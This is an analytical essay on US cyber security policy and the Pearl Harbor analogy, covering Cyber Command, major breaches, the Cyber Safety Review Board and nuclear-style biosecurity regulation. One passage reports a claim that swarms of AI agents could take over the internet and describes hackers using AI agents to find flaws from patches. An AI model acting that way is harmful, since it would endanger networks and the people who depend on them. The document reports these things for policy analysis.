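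Nobody outside the government knew the initiative's exact cost, because most of it was secret. Kaplan reports that the administration asked for $18 billion over five years, while Clarke puts the figure at $50 billion over the same period. A trade publication reported a request of $3.6 billion for the 2011 budget year, which would total $18 billion over five years if spending stayed level. That makes Kaplan's figure more plausible, but spending on secret programmes rarely stays level, and Kaplan and Clarke may have counted different things. Either figure is much larger than the $3 billion the Defense Science Board had wanted in 1997. Testing how well the Pearl Harbor analogy raised money would require comparing these requests with what Congress approved, which is difficult because of the secrecy.

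### The Air Force's bid and the new command

While the White House was working on its initiative, the armed services were competing over who would fight in cyberspace. In December 2005 the Air Force added cyberspace to its mission statement, alongside air and space. It announced its own cyber command in 2006 and opened a provisional headquarters in 2007. It also told television viewers in an advertisement that the Pentagon would be attacked three million times that day.

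The other services had their own networks and hackers and did not want the Air Force in charge of them. In June 2008 Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, removed the Air Force's two top leaders after serious mistakes in its handling of nuclear weapons. In August the Air Force suspended its plans for the command, and in October it settled for a smaller cyber unit under its Space Command.

Soon afterwards the military discovered malicious software on its classified networks. It had probably arrived on an infected memory stick in the Middle East. The operation to remove it, Buckshot Yankee, took more than a year. At the time one joint organisation defended military networks and another, linked to the NSA, planned attacks on foreign ones. In November 2008 Gates put the defensive organisation under the commander of the offensive one, who was also the director of the NSA. In June 2009 he ordered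 the creation of US Cyber Command, which combined the two organisations at Fort Meade in Maryland, the NSA's headquarters.

William Lynn, Gates's deputy, later called the intrusion a turning point in American cyber defence. He was defending a new command at the time and had an interest in presenting it as a response to an attack. But Gates's order of November 2008 came within weeks of the discovery and dealt with a problem the intrusion had exposed, which is good evidence that the intrusion mattered. It cannot fully explain the new command, because the Air Force had been trying to create a cyber command for two years before anyone found the software.

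In 1996 Deutch asked for a cyberwar centre at the NSA. The agency had the skilled people and the access to foreign networks, and its directors had long wanted a bigger role. By 2009 a similar institution existed there.

### Branch's argument about the word "domain"

Jordan Branch thinks that language did help to create Cyber Command, but *What's in a Name?* focuses on the foundational metaphor in "cyberspace domain" rather than on the Pearl Harbor speeches. He traces the label through military documents. In 2000 the Joint Chiefs of Staff published *Joint Vision 2020*, which set out how the forces should develop and listed information as a domain along with land, sea, air and space. Their 2004 National Military Strategy replaced information with cyberspace, and a separate military strategy for cyberspace followed in 2006. By the time Gates created Cyber Command, officers had been using the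 label officially for five years.

Branch argues that the label "domain" matters because it invites comparisons with a physical place, which people can enter, hold or lose, and whose borders they can cross. An enemy who gets into a network becomes an invader, and officers can talk about manoeuvre, superiority and freedom of action as they would at sea. Calling cyberspace a domain of conflict also makes it sound natural that the armed forces should protect it, because their job is to protect places from enemies.

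The label also has implications for how the Pentagon should organise itself. The American military trains and equips its forces largely by domain, with an army for land, a navy for the sea and an air force for the air, so someone has to take responsibility for a new domain. The Air Force used this reasoning to claim cyberspace. But all the services depended on computer networks to operate in their own domains, so the same reasoning could support a joint command drawing forces from every service. Branch argues that particular interests in the Defense Department used the domain framework to support the creation of Cyber Command, and he calls the language "essential" to the military's growing role in cyber security.

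Some people in the military expected words to have this sort of influence. A 2009 *Cyber Warfare Lexicon*, quoted by Lawson and Middleton, described language as "primarily the means by which we think". The cyber strategist Martin Libicki objected to the word "domain" because he agreed that it had influence. In his 2012 article *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain*, he argued that the label would lead commanders to conclusions that did not come from observing how networks behave.

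In 2010 Lynn published *Defending a New Domain* in *Foreign Affairs*. The most public objection to describing cyberspace as a battlefield came from the Department of Homeland Security, which was responsible for civilian networks. In February 2011 its deputy secretary, Jane Holl Lute, and her colleague Bruce McConnell argued in *Wired* that cyberspace was "fundamentally a civilian space" and compared it to a neighbourhood, a library, a marketplace and a school yard. They wrote that soldiers should protect the military's part of it, but that most of it belonged to civilians.

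Both departments described cyberspace as a place. A marketplace needs shopkeepers who lock their doors and perhaps some police, whereas a domain of war needs troops. Branch treats the dispute as evidence that officials understood the consequences of their choice of words. Senior people in Homeland Security would have had little reason to attack a metaphor that made no difference to their department.

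### What might have happened under another name

Calling the language essential implies that, with another vocabulary, the military would have a smaller part in cyber security or would have organised its part differently.

Before the Pentagon began calling cyberspace a "domain", it usually spoke of "information operations". A 2003 Defense Department plan grouped computer attacks with electronic warfare, deception, psychological operations and keeping plans secret. If hacking belongs in that group, it is a technique that any commander might use, and the sensible policy is to give every headquarters some people who can do it. The United States has no separate command for deception, and it would have been harder to argue for one for hacking on this view.

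The second alternative was Homeland Security's civilian vocabulary. If officials had thought of networks mainly as a marketplace, they might have spent more on inspectors and less on military teams. This counterfactual is less convincing because the Defense Department, which employs more than a million troops, had no reason to adopt a vocabulary that gave troops a smaller role. Someone would have had to impose it on the Pentagon, and anyone with the power to do that could have limited the Pentagon's role directly.

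The first counterfactual is fairer, since both vocabularies belonged to the same department, but events before 2004 count somewhat against it. The Pentagon created a joint unit for network defence in 1998, when it still spoke of information warfare, and later enlarged the unit's duties, so a joint organisation did not depend on the word "domain". The label may still help to explain why the Pentagon turned these units into a command with a four-star general and forces from each service, rather than leaving them as a staff within another headquarters.

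The Air Force's failure supports the same conclusion. Both the Air Force and the supporters of a joint command called cyberspace a domain, so the word did not decide between them. Rivalry among the services did, and the dismissals of June 2008 contributed. Both proposals gave the job to a military organisation. If Branch is right, we should look for the label's effect in how few people inside the Pentagon argued for a non-military organisation, rather than in which proposal won.

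Comparing the Defense and Homeland Security departments is difficult for the same reason as comparing Republicans and Democrats in 1991, because the two departments used different language but also wanted different things. The dispute behind their rivalry is also older than the Department of Homeland Security. Members of Congress were already having the argument of 2011 in the 1980s, when hardly anyone in government said "cyberspace". When Reagan gave the NSA its role in 1984, they objected to a military agency supervising civilian computers, and in 1987 they passed a law that gave most of this work to a civilian standards agency.

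The design of Cyber Command shows traces of the idea of cyberspace as a domain, but almost none of the Pearl Harbor analogy. Each service supplied its own component, as it would to a command responsible for a region of the world. This arrangement suits a region where armies and fleets have to work together more obviously than it suits computer networks, where Army and Navy hackers do much the same job. But the services' own interests would also explain it, since they already trained, paid and promoted all the people the command needed.

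The head of the command also ran the NSA. This was the command's most unusual feature, and it does not fit the label, since commanding ships does not put an admiral in charge of an intelligence agency. Gates combined the jobs because the new command depended on the agency's staff, equipment and access, and that reason would have been just as good whatever people called cyberspace.

Officials who warned of a digital Pearl Harbor, from Gorelick to Panetta, mostly described attacks on power, transport and banking. But Cyber Command's first responsibility was to operate and defend the military's own networks. It had no general authority over private power companies, and Homeland Security had the main federal responsibility for protecting civilian infrastructure. If the government had designed its institutions around the attack it warned of, it would have started with the companies that ran those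 systems.

### Panetta and the vote in the Senate

Leon Panetta had used the analogy for some time before his New York speech. At his confirmation hearing in June 2011, he said that "the next Pearl Harbor" could be a cyber attack that crippled the power grid and the security and financial systems, according to NC JOLT's *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?* (2016). Perera writes that Senator Lindsey Graham easily got him to repeat the warning a year later. Cyber Command already existed by then, but it did not sponsor Goldman and Arquilla's work on the analogy until later.

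Perera also objected that nobody could say who the Japanese were supposed to be. Reporters had just revealed that the United States had helped to create Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. He wrote that officials would therefore find it hard to explain why Americans were not the Japanese in the analogy.

Panetta gave his speech in October 2012, before Congress had settled the fate of the Cybersecurity Act. The Atlantic Council's *Hazard, Outrage and Panetta's Cyber Speech* treats the speech as an attempt to alarm people who were too calm about a serious risk. It considers the Pearl Harbor image a possible starting point, but says that too many Americans still doubted that they needed a new law, and that the government had not given them the facts clearly.

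The bill needed 60 votes to proceed in the Senate. It received 52, with 46 against, on 2 August, before the speech, and 51, with 47 against, on 14 November, a month after it. The one-vote difference means little, and an election had taken place in between, but if Panetta's warning changed any senators' minds, they were too few to show in the result. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because it feared that its security standards would burden businesses. Company representatives had similarly resisted the Marsh commission's proposals in 1997. In February 2013 President Obama issued an order for voluntary standards instead.

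Gates had created Cyber Command with a memorandum to his own department. He needed the president's support and eventually money from Congress, but he did not have to win a vote on whether the command should exist or persuade any company to accept new rules. This difference in procedure largely explains why the command was running by 2010, while the civilian law that Panetta had used the Pearl Harbor analogy to argue for never passed.

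## Threats that the Pearl Harbor analogy left out

Lewis (2018) asked why no cyber Pearl Harbor had come after more than two decades of warnings. During that time, hackers stole government files, interfered in an election and extorted money from companies. Critics of the analogy say that officials who were waiting for one destructive attack paid too little attention to these steadier harms.

Officials knew about the smaller harms. According to a note in James Wirtz's chapter in Goldman and Arquilla's volume, General Keith Alexander, the first head of Cyber Command, wrote an assessment in March 2012 with "Preventing a Pearl Harbor Environment" in its title. That July he called the theft of companies' secrets through computer networks the greatest transfer of wealth in history. The critics therefore need to show that the analogy affected what officials did about these harms.

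### Stolen records

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had copied its files. They had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including details of applicants' debts, drug use and relatives abroad, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. American officials blamed China. The theft caused no destruction or deaths, so it fell far short of Leon Panetta's definition of a cyber Pearl Harbor, but a foreign intelligence service could use the files for years to identify American officials or put pressure on them.

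The agency's inspector general had criticised its security long before the theft, and in November 2014 suggested shutting down systems that had no valid security authorisation. The agency had not even required everyone logging in to pass a second check beyond a password. Someone worried about derailed trains and blacked-out cities would probably not have made a personnel office a high priority for protection, which supports the critics' argument. But the government had been spending billions of dollars since 2008 on defending federal networks, including this one. Poor management explains the failure at least as well as a misleading analogy does.

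Another, simpler explanation for the mild American response is that the United States spies on other governments too, so it has good reason not to treat spying as an act of war. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that one had to "kind of salute the Chinese" and that the United States would have taken the same opportunity.

### The 2016 election

In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and arranged for them to be published. Separately, staff at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people on its platform might have seen the company's posts, but this figure doesn't measure how many votes the posts changed.

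Jordan Branch's comparison of the Defense and Homeland Security departments helps explain the response. Homeland Security had described cyberspace as a mainly civilian place. It offered to check the states' election systems for weaknesses, and in January 2017 it classified them as critical infrastructure, over the objections of some state officials who feared a federal takeover. The Defense Department, which had described cyberspace as a "domain" of conflict, eventually took offensive action when its Cyber Command cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access on the day of the 2018 congressional elections.

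Each department acted as its language would suggest, but its staff and legal powers could also explain what it did. Neither had a ready response to the leaked emails and false accounts, which is better evidence of the language's influence. The Pentagon's older heading of "information operations" had grouped hacking with deception and psychological operations, a combination that describes the Russian campaign rather well. Once officers treated cyberspace as a domain of its own, they could more easily think about protecting networks without considering what people read on them.

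This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a label narrowed official thinking, but the label was not the only obstacle. Barack Obama worried about appearing to help Clinton, and the US constitution limits what any department can do about political speech.

Politicians can also stretch the Pearl Harbor analogy to cover harm without physical destruction. In a book foreword drawn from remarks on a 7 December anniversary, Senator Mark Warner compared Russia's interference in the 2016 US election with Pearl Harbor because both were intelligence failures. But he was speaking after the event, when nobody needed to predict what form the attack would take.

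### SolarWinds

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network management software. About 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers then broke into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies, mostly to read their emails and documents. They had been inside for months when FireEye, a private security firm, discovered them in December while investigating the theft of its own tools.

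By then Cyber Command was doing more than preparing for one large attack. In 2018 it had adopted a strategy of continuous operations against foreign hackers, arguing that rivals were gaining ground through steady activity short of war. The Cato Institute criticised the new offensive policies as likely to cause escalation, but it also thought that cyber conflict so far had consisted of covert operations, not a cyber Pearl Harbor.

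The government still missed the intrusion, although the command had corrected its view of the threat two years earlier. Two weaknesses contributed, neither of which has much to do with Pearl Harbor. The government's network sensors mainly looked for known signs of malicious software, but this code arrived in a trusted update. Federal agencies also knew little about how their suppliers built and protected their products.

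### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021 a criminal gang called DarkSide used it against Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel consumed on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid $4.4 million. Drivers emptied petrol stations across the south-east.

The attackers hit exactly the kind of target Panetta had warned about, but they wanted money. They got in through an old account protected only by a password and attacked the company's business computers rather than the equipment that moves the fuel. The repair was cheap, and threatening a gang like this with military retaliation is not very useful.

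Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration issued the first compulsory cyber security rules for pipelines. The Senate had blocked a broader set of standards in 2012, despite Panetta's speech. The petrol shortage evidently moved officials more than the analogy had, but it gave them no new powers. The agency could have regulated pipelines years earlier but had chosen voluntary guidelines.

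Nobody knows the total cost of ransomware. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $814 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. The FBI recorded only about $12 million in American ransomware losses for 2024, because its figure leaves out lost business and many victims report no amount or never contact the bureau. Losses reported to the FBI from all internet crime came to $16.6 billion that year. Wilson (2026), in *The AI cyber threat is already here*, reports that hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A single theft of that size would equal more than a third of the FBI's 2024 total, enough to distort such annual figures.

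### Harbor lights

*Panetta's Wrong About a Cyber 'Pearl Harbor'* (Arquilla, 2012) draws a better analogy for these harms from the same war. After Germany declared war on the United States, its submarines hunted ships along the East Coast at night, spotting them against the city lights. Mayors resisted a blackout because it would hurt business. The submarines sank more than a million tons of shipping in the first four months of 1942 before the cities went dark and merchant ships began sailing in escorted convoys.

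In Arquilla's analogy, the lit-up ships stand for companies losing their designs to spies, armed forces that depend on privately owned networks, and home computers that hackers have taken over to use in other attacks. The analogy implies that many people should each accept a small burden to reduce a steady loss. That would have been a good argument for requiring a second login check at a personnel office or a pipeline company.

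Arquilla rejects the Pearl Harbor analogy because it encourages people to build strong defences around a few places. He says the internet has alternative routes and no single point whose loss would be disastrous. SolarWinds counts against this claim, since one supplier's update gave attackers a way into 18,000 organisations. Perkovich and Levite published his harbor lights argument in the same volume as a chapter by Emily Goldman and Michael Warner on why a digital Pearl Harbor "makes sense" and is possible.

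### Wirtz's defence of the analogy

Wirtz makes a more careful case for the Pearl Harbor analogy in Goldman and Arquilla's collection. In his scenario, the weaker state knows it would lose a long war, so it makes a quick seizure and hopes its opponent will accept the loss rather than go to war. The stronger state sees the signs but dismisses them because the plan looks too foolish to be real.

Hacking suits such a plan because American forces depend on networks for supplies, communications and targeting. A state could disable those networks for a while without killing many people, so Americans might be less willing to fight afterwards. Wirtz's cyber Pearl Harbor is brief and local and causes surprisingly little death and destruction, so it is nearly the opposite of Panetta's.

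A useful lesson of Wirtz's version is that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who has already planned for them. Roosevelt had moved the fleet to Hawaii to deter Japan, but the move put it within Japan's reach.

Events in Ukraine support parts of both versions. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers there, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv. But the first blackout lasted only a few hours and the second about an hour, partly because engineers could still operate the switches by hand.

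Gartzke (2013) argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that attacks through networks achieve little unless an army follows them up, because the damage is temporary. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network that the Ukrainian military used, but Ukraine kept fighting. This combination of hacking and invasion was close to the one that Wirtz described, except that the attacker was the stronger side.

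American officials have since found a threat that looks even more like his scenario. In February 2024 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly warned about a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon. It had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and in some cases had stayed for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denied involvement.

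The analogy helps explain why hackers would stay in a water company's network and take almost nothing, which theft does not easily explain. An analyst who had read Wirtz would ask whether China wanted to delay American forces during an attack on Taiwan. But the group hid its traffic by taking over old office and home routers that no longer received security updates, and replacing those routers would also have helped against thieves.

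### What AI changed in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Cyber security experts Wilson interviewed were more worried about states and criminals who already use AI. Many thought AI leaders' worst cases were distracting people from attacks already under way, which is also an old complaint about the Pearl Harbor analogy. Robert Lee, who runs the security firm Dragos, said the situation was "worse than most people realise", though not as bad as people want to imagine.

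AI makes very large attacks easier to carry out. States with enough resources could always find software flaws eventually, but Adam Segal told the Council on Foreign Relations that people can now find them and turn them into working attacks faster and on a larger scale. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a Google report on hackers who use AI agents to take apart security patches and work out which flaws they fix. The hackers can then attack anyone who is slow to install the patch. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, said AI was still better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

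This strengthens the defence of the analogy, because a state planning a surprise attack would have more ways in. But AI also makes theft and extortion easier, and there are far more criminals than states preparing for war. Only a few governments have both a reason to attempt the gamble Wirtz describes and the military strength to follow it through. The more likely result is many more incidents like those at Colonial Pipeline and Binance, along with a somewhat higher chance of a catastrophic surprise attack.

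Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, places the AI companies' warnings in a longer history. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that the companies were rehearsing for "the day after" an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyber attack, and hurrying to educate Congress about it. The phrase comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US military, later adopted it for planning exercises. In a study published in 1996, RAND imagined Iran launching devastating cyber attacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson judged cyber attacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far. This is only one war, and Iran may not have had the best AI models, but there are few chances to compare such a scenario with the conflict it described.

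### Outages without an attacker

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, its longest such stop in 25 years. Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase's payments and a classified NSA network also failed within days. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyber attack or of any link between the failures. Somebody broke into an unclassified CIA system that month, but that was a separate incident.

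The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA failure on the rush to patch flaws found by AI, but *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) gives other causes for the other failures. A faulty fix that Microsoft installed in July did no visible harm until traffic surged while nearly 14% of capacity was offline. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding. The FAA suspected two sites that had flooded its network with data. At one of them, in Arkansas, a contractor was installing a new router. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights afterwards, though not all because of the stop.

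Wirtz warned in 2014 that patches could create new weaknesses and that an operator's mistake could spread through a whole network, but he was considering how such accidents might help an enemy. The November outages apparently involved no enemy, and deterrence cannot prevent mistakes such as a badly configured router. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds outages without an attacker more alarming than an attack.

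### A board modelled on air-crash investigation

Plane crash investigators do not assume that somebody caused the crash on purpose. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) establishes what happened, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds breach and within days of the Colonial Pipeline attack, President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board to do something similar for computer networks. Greene (2025), who led the team that drafted the order, says in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that the team modelled the board only loosely on the NTSB.

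| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Independent agency | Within Homeland Security, reporting through CISA |
| Members | Five, working full time | 15, with other jobs in government or the private sector |
| Choice of cases | The law requires it to investigate civil aviation accidents | The president, the homeland security secretary or the head of CISA assigned them |
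| Evidence | Can compel people to provide it | Relied on voluntary cooperation |

Biden ordered the board to start with SolarWinds, but the board never reviewed that intrusion. Its first report, in 2022, was about a flaw in Log4j, free software that programmers had built into products everywhere. The second covered Lapsus$, a group of hackers who got into large companies with simple tricks, and recommended login methods that are harder to fool. The third found that Chinese hackers had read senior American officials' email in 2023 because of a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. The hackers could have opened essentially any account on the company's online email service.

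After the third report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Greene, who later served on the board, gives it credit for this. Microsoft had started a security programme before the report came out, and Russian hackers had embarrassed it again in January 2024, so the board was probably one influence among several. But the report dealt with espionage, which the usual Pearl Harbor scenario leaves out, and named specific mistakes that a company could correct.

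The air-crash analogy also misled its users, because a crash is over by the time investigators arrive, whereas hackers may still be inside a network. In late 2024 the board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, while those companies were still trying to get the hackers out. Some of them hesitated to share information with CISA in case it reached the board. This mistrust came from departing from the NTSB model, since the NTSB is independent. Greene thinks that failing to separate the board from CISA was perhaps his team's biggest mistake.

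The board also never investigated an accident, although the NTSB mostly investigates accidents. Hanson points out that the board's charter defined incidents by the harm done and did not require a hacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the board did not review the incident. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists a co-founder of CrowdStrike and a vice president at Google among the members. Members often had to withdraw from cases because of such connections.

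In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members, ending the Salt Typhoon review. The Department of Homeland Security said it was cutting costs. In a letter published in May, Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted the department to review the board's structure first, because he saw no safeguard against conflicts of interest. Trump left Biden's order in force but had appointed no new members by November 2026.

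The board's members were easy to remove because no statute established it and few people's careers depended on it. Cyber Command had thousands of staff and four armed services with a stake in it, and this difference fits the justification view.

After the outages, the organisations investigated their own failures. The FAA worked with the contractor that had been installing the router, and Microsoft wrote its own report. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, notes that the White House had no national cyber director at the time and that CISA had lacked a permanent head since January 2025.

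Two bills would create a successor to Biden's board. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the first, which Senator Ed Markey proposed in September. His board would investigate AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. It would be independent and could compel evidence, so it would be closer to the NTSB than Biden's was. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the second, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced in November, during the outages. Their bill would put the new board inside CISA, the arrangement that Greene regrets. Both bills were still in committee in November and will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027.

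## Nuclear models in the governance of biotechnology

Unlike the team that designed the Cyber Safety Review Board, officials who regulate dangerous microbes have seldom said which institutions they were borrowing from, but critics have often accused them of copying the controls on nuclear weapons. In 2009 five members of a US government advisory board called this the "nuclearization" of biology, meaning that the government had begun to guard microbes much as it guards plutonium. Biologists and diplomats in the 1970s also knew of the nuclear example but mostly chose other designs.

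### Asilomar and the example of the physicists

In July 1974, molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

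Both admirers of the Asilomar conference and critics of recombinant DNA research compared biologists with the atomic physicists. In 1939 Leo Szilard had tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results on nuclear fission from Germany, and after the war many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned to control it. Asilomar's admirers thought biologists were taking responsibility earlier than the physicists had. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who opposed the research, wrote in his 1978 memoir that scientists had mistreated a nucleus twice, first by splitting the atom and then by manipulating heredity.

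The nuclear comparison gave biologists a reason to act early, but it had little effect on the rules they wrote. Drawing on existing laboratory practice, they graded experiments by estimated risk and matched each grade to a level of containment, from ordinary precautions to sealed laboratories. Unlike Szilard, who had worried about who would read his results, the Asilomar organisers were concerned about accidents. One of them, David Baltimore, opened the meeting by excluding biological warfare from the agenda.

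The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1977 members of Congress proposed several bills, including one to create an independent national commission, but none passed. NIH relaxed its guidelines over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

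### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. Diplomats had finished it in 1972, four years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged most countries to accept international inspections. They did not include a similar requirement in the convention.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, partly because its ban depends on purpose. Harris explains in *Dual-Use Threats* that it covers biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The same microbe can therefore be legal in a vaccine plant and illegal in a weapons plant, and an inspector who found it would still have to establish its purpose. The Soviet Union also refused to let foreign inspectors in.

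Nuclear weapons influenced the American decision to give up biological weapons, although not as a model for controlling them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued to Richard Nixon's administration that germ weapons could give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing, and that a country with a nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain by showing them how. Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em".

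Governments may also have seen little point in paying for verification. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count only about two dozen countries that have had biological weapons programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once. They attribute the low number mainly to the weapons' poor military value, and think states readily ban weapons they consider useless.

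The Soviet Union was the main exception. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed about 65,000 people, many in apparently civilian institutes. Western intelligence badly underestimated the programme. Cross and Carus note that nuclear tests are visible and that nuclear weapons technology has an unmistakable purpose, whereas research on biological weapons looks almost the same as medical research. For example, analysts know a good deal about Taiwan's secret nuclear programme but hardly anything about the biological one it may have had in the same period.

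From 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and open them to visits. George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in July 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that methods that had worked for other weapons would not work for biological ones. Harris also gives less principled reasons for the rejection: Bush's officials disliked arms control in general, and government departments had long wanted to keep inspectors away from American biodefence work and drug companies.

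Two months later, someone began mailing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. Within a year, the same administration had signed laws that required American laboratories to register dangerous microbes, put their staff through background checks and admit federal inspectors.

### How the select agent programme works

These laws built on a smaller scheme. In the mid-1990s a microbiologist with links to white supremacists ordered dangerous bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Congress responded with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which it passed a year after the Oklahoma City bombing. From 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving certain pathogens, which the government called select agents. A laboratory that already had select agents and never shipped any did not have to tell anyone.

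Edwards (2014), in *The Ethics and Governance of Dual-Use Synthetic Biology*, traces how US regulation of select agents grew after the anthrax letters. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 made it a crime for certain categories of people to possess these agents, and two laws of 2002 extended regulation to every laboratory that had them.

The programme starts with a list of about 60 agents and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) chooses those that severely threaten human health, and the Department of Agriculture chooses those that threaten animals and plants. They review the list at least every two years. Since 2012 they have also marked the agents most suitable for misuse as Tier 1, which brings stricter security.

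Any institution that wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register. It names a responsible official and tells the government which agents it will keep, which rooms it will keep them in, and who will have access. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 institutions were registered in 2024, of which 36% were academic and 17% commercial. Just over half had registered for Tier 1 agents.

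Everyone with access to the agents needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks whether the person belongs to a barred category. These categories include people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and many nationals of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had active approvals, and the programme had refused 18 during the year. People who work with Tier 1 agents also go through a wider suitability assessment, which their employer must keep up to date.

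Inspectors visit each laboratory before it is registered and regularly afterwards. They made 196 inspections in 2024. A separate summary from the Federal Select Agent Program records 164 final inspection reports for 2025, including some for inspections made late in 2024. Only two visits that year led to an order for immediate action. Laboratories must also keep an inventory, get approval before each transfer and report any theft, loss or release. The programme reports these incidents to Congress every year.

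| Step | Closest practice for fissile material | How well it suits microbes |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | The law names the few materials that can fuel a bomb | Poorly, because there are many dangerous microbes and scientists can alter them |
| Registration | Companies need a licence to hold the material | Well, for laboratories that obey the law |
| Personnel checks | Staff need clearances, and employers monitor their reliability | Partly, because people outside the programme can obtain some agents from nature |
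| Inventory | Operators account for the material by weight | Poorly, because microbes multiply |
| Inspection | Officials compare the records with the stock | Well for safety and locks, less well for quantities |

Edwards reproduces a comparison of fissile material and pathogens by the biosecurity scholar Jonathan Tucker. Fissile material does not occur in nature in a form that can fuel a bomb. It is expensive to make, emits detectable radiation and is kept at a limited number of sites. Most pathogens occur in nature, are cheap to grow, give off no detectable signal and have many legitimate uses in medicine.

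The problem with the nuclear model is clearest in inventory. A power company that loses plutonium has less of it, but someone can take a trace of a bacterial culture and grow more without changing the laboratory's count of vials. The regulators partly recognised this, since they require a count of samples in long-term storage rather than a running total of everything a scientist is growing. Even that count is difficult. In 2009 the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, stopped most of its research to check its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in its database. Of the nine losses reported across the whole programme in 2024, eight were errors in the records, and in the ninth the laboratory found the missing material.

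Such errors can have serious consequences for scientists. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials were missing. Dozens of FBI agents investigated, and he then said he had probably destroyed the vials by accident. A jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him of 47 other charges, mostly over payments for clinical trials, and he went to prison.

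### The Fink report

Scientists also worried about another nuclear precedent, official secrecy. Under American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, whoever they work for. Most biologists, by contrast, publish everything. In 2002 a team at Stony Brook University in New York published an account of making poliovirus from commercially ordered DNA, and members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution calling for a review of the rules on publishing and classifying research.

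A group of journal editors and scientists responded in 2003 by promising to look out for dangerous papers and, where necessary, to change or reject them. Edwards reports that they cited how scientists had handled nuclear technology as evidence that scientists could lead on this issue too. They thus used nuclear history to argue for keeping officials out. Edwards also quotes two arms control specialists who thought scientific organisations had moved quickly to head off government restrictions.

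The most influential proposal came from a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective. It proposed that the local biosafety committees set up under the 1976 guidelines do most of the reviewing. The committee therefore extended the Asilomar approach, which bases oversight on an experiment's possible effects, rather than the select agent approach, which bases it on the pathogens and toxins a laboratory holds.

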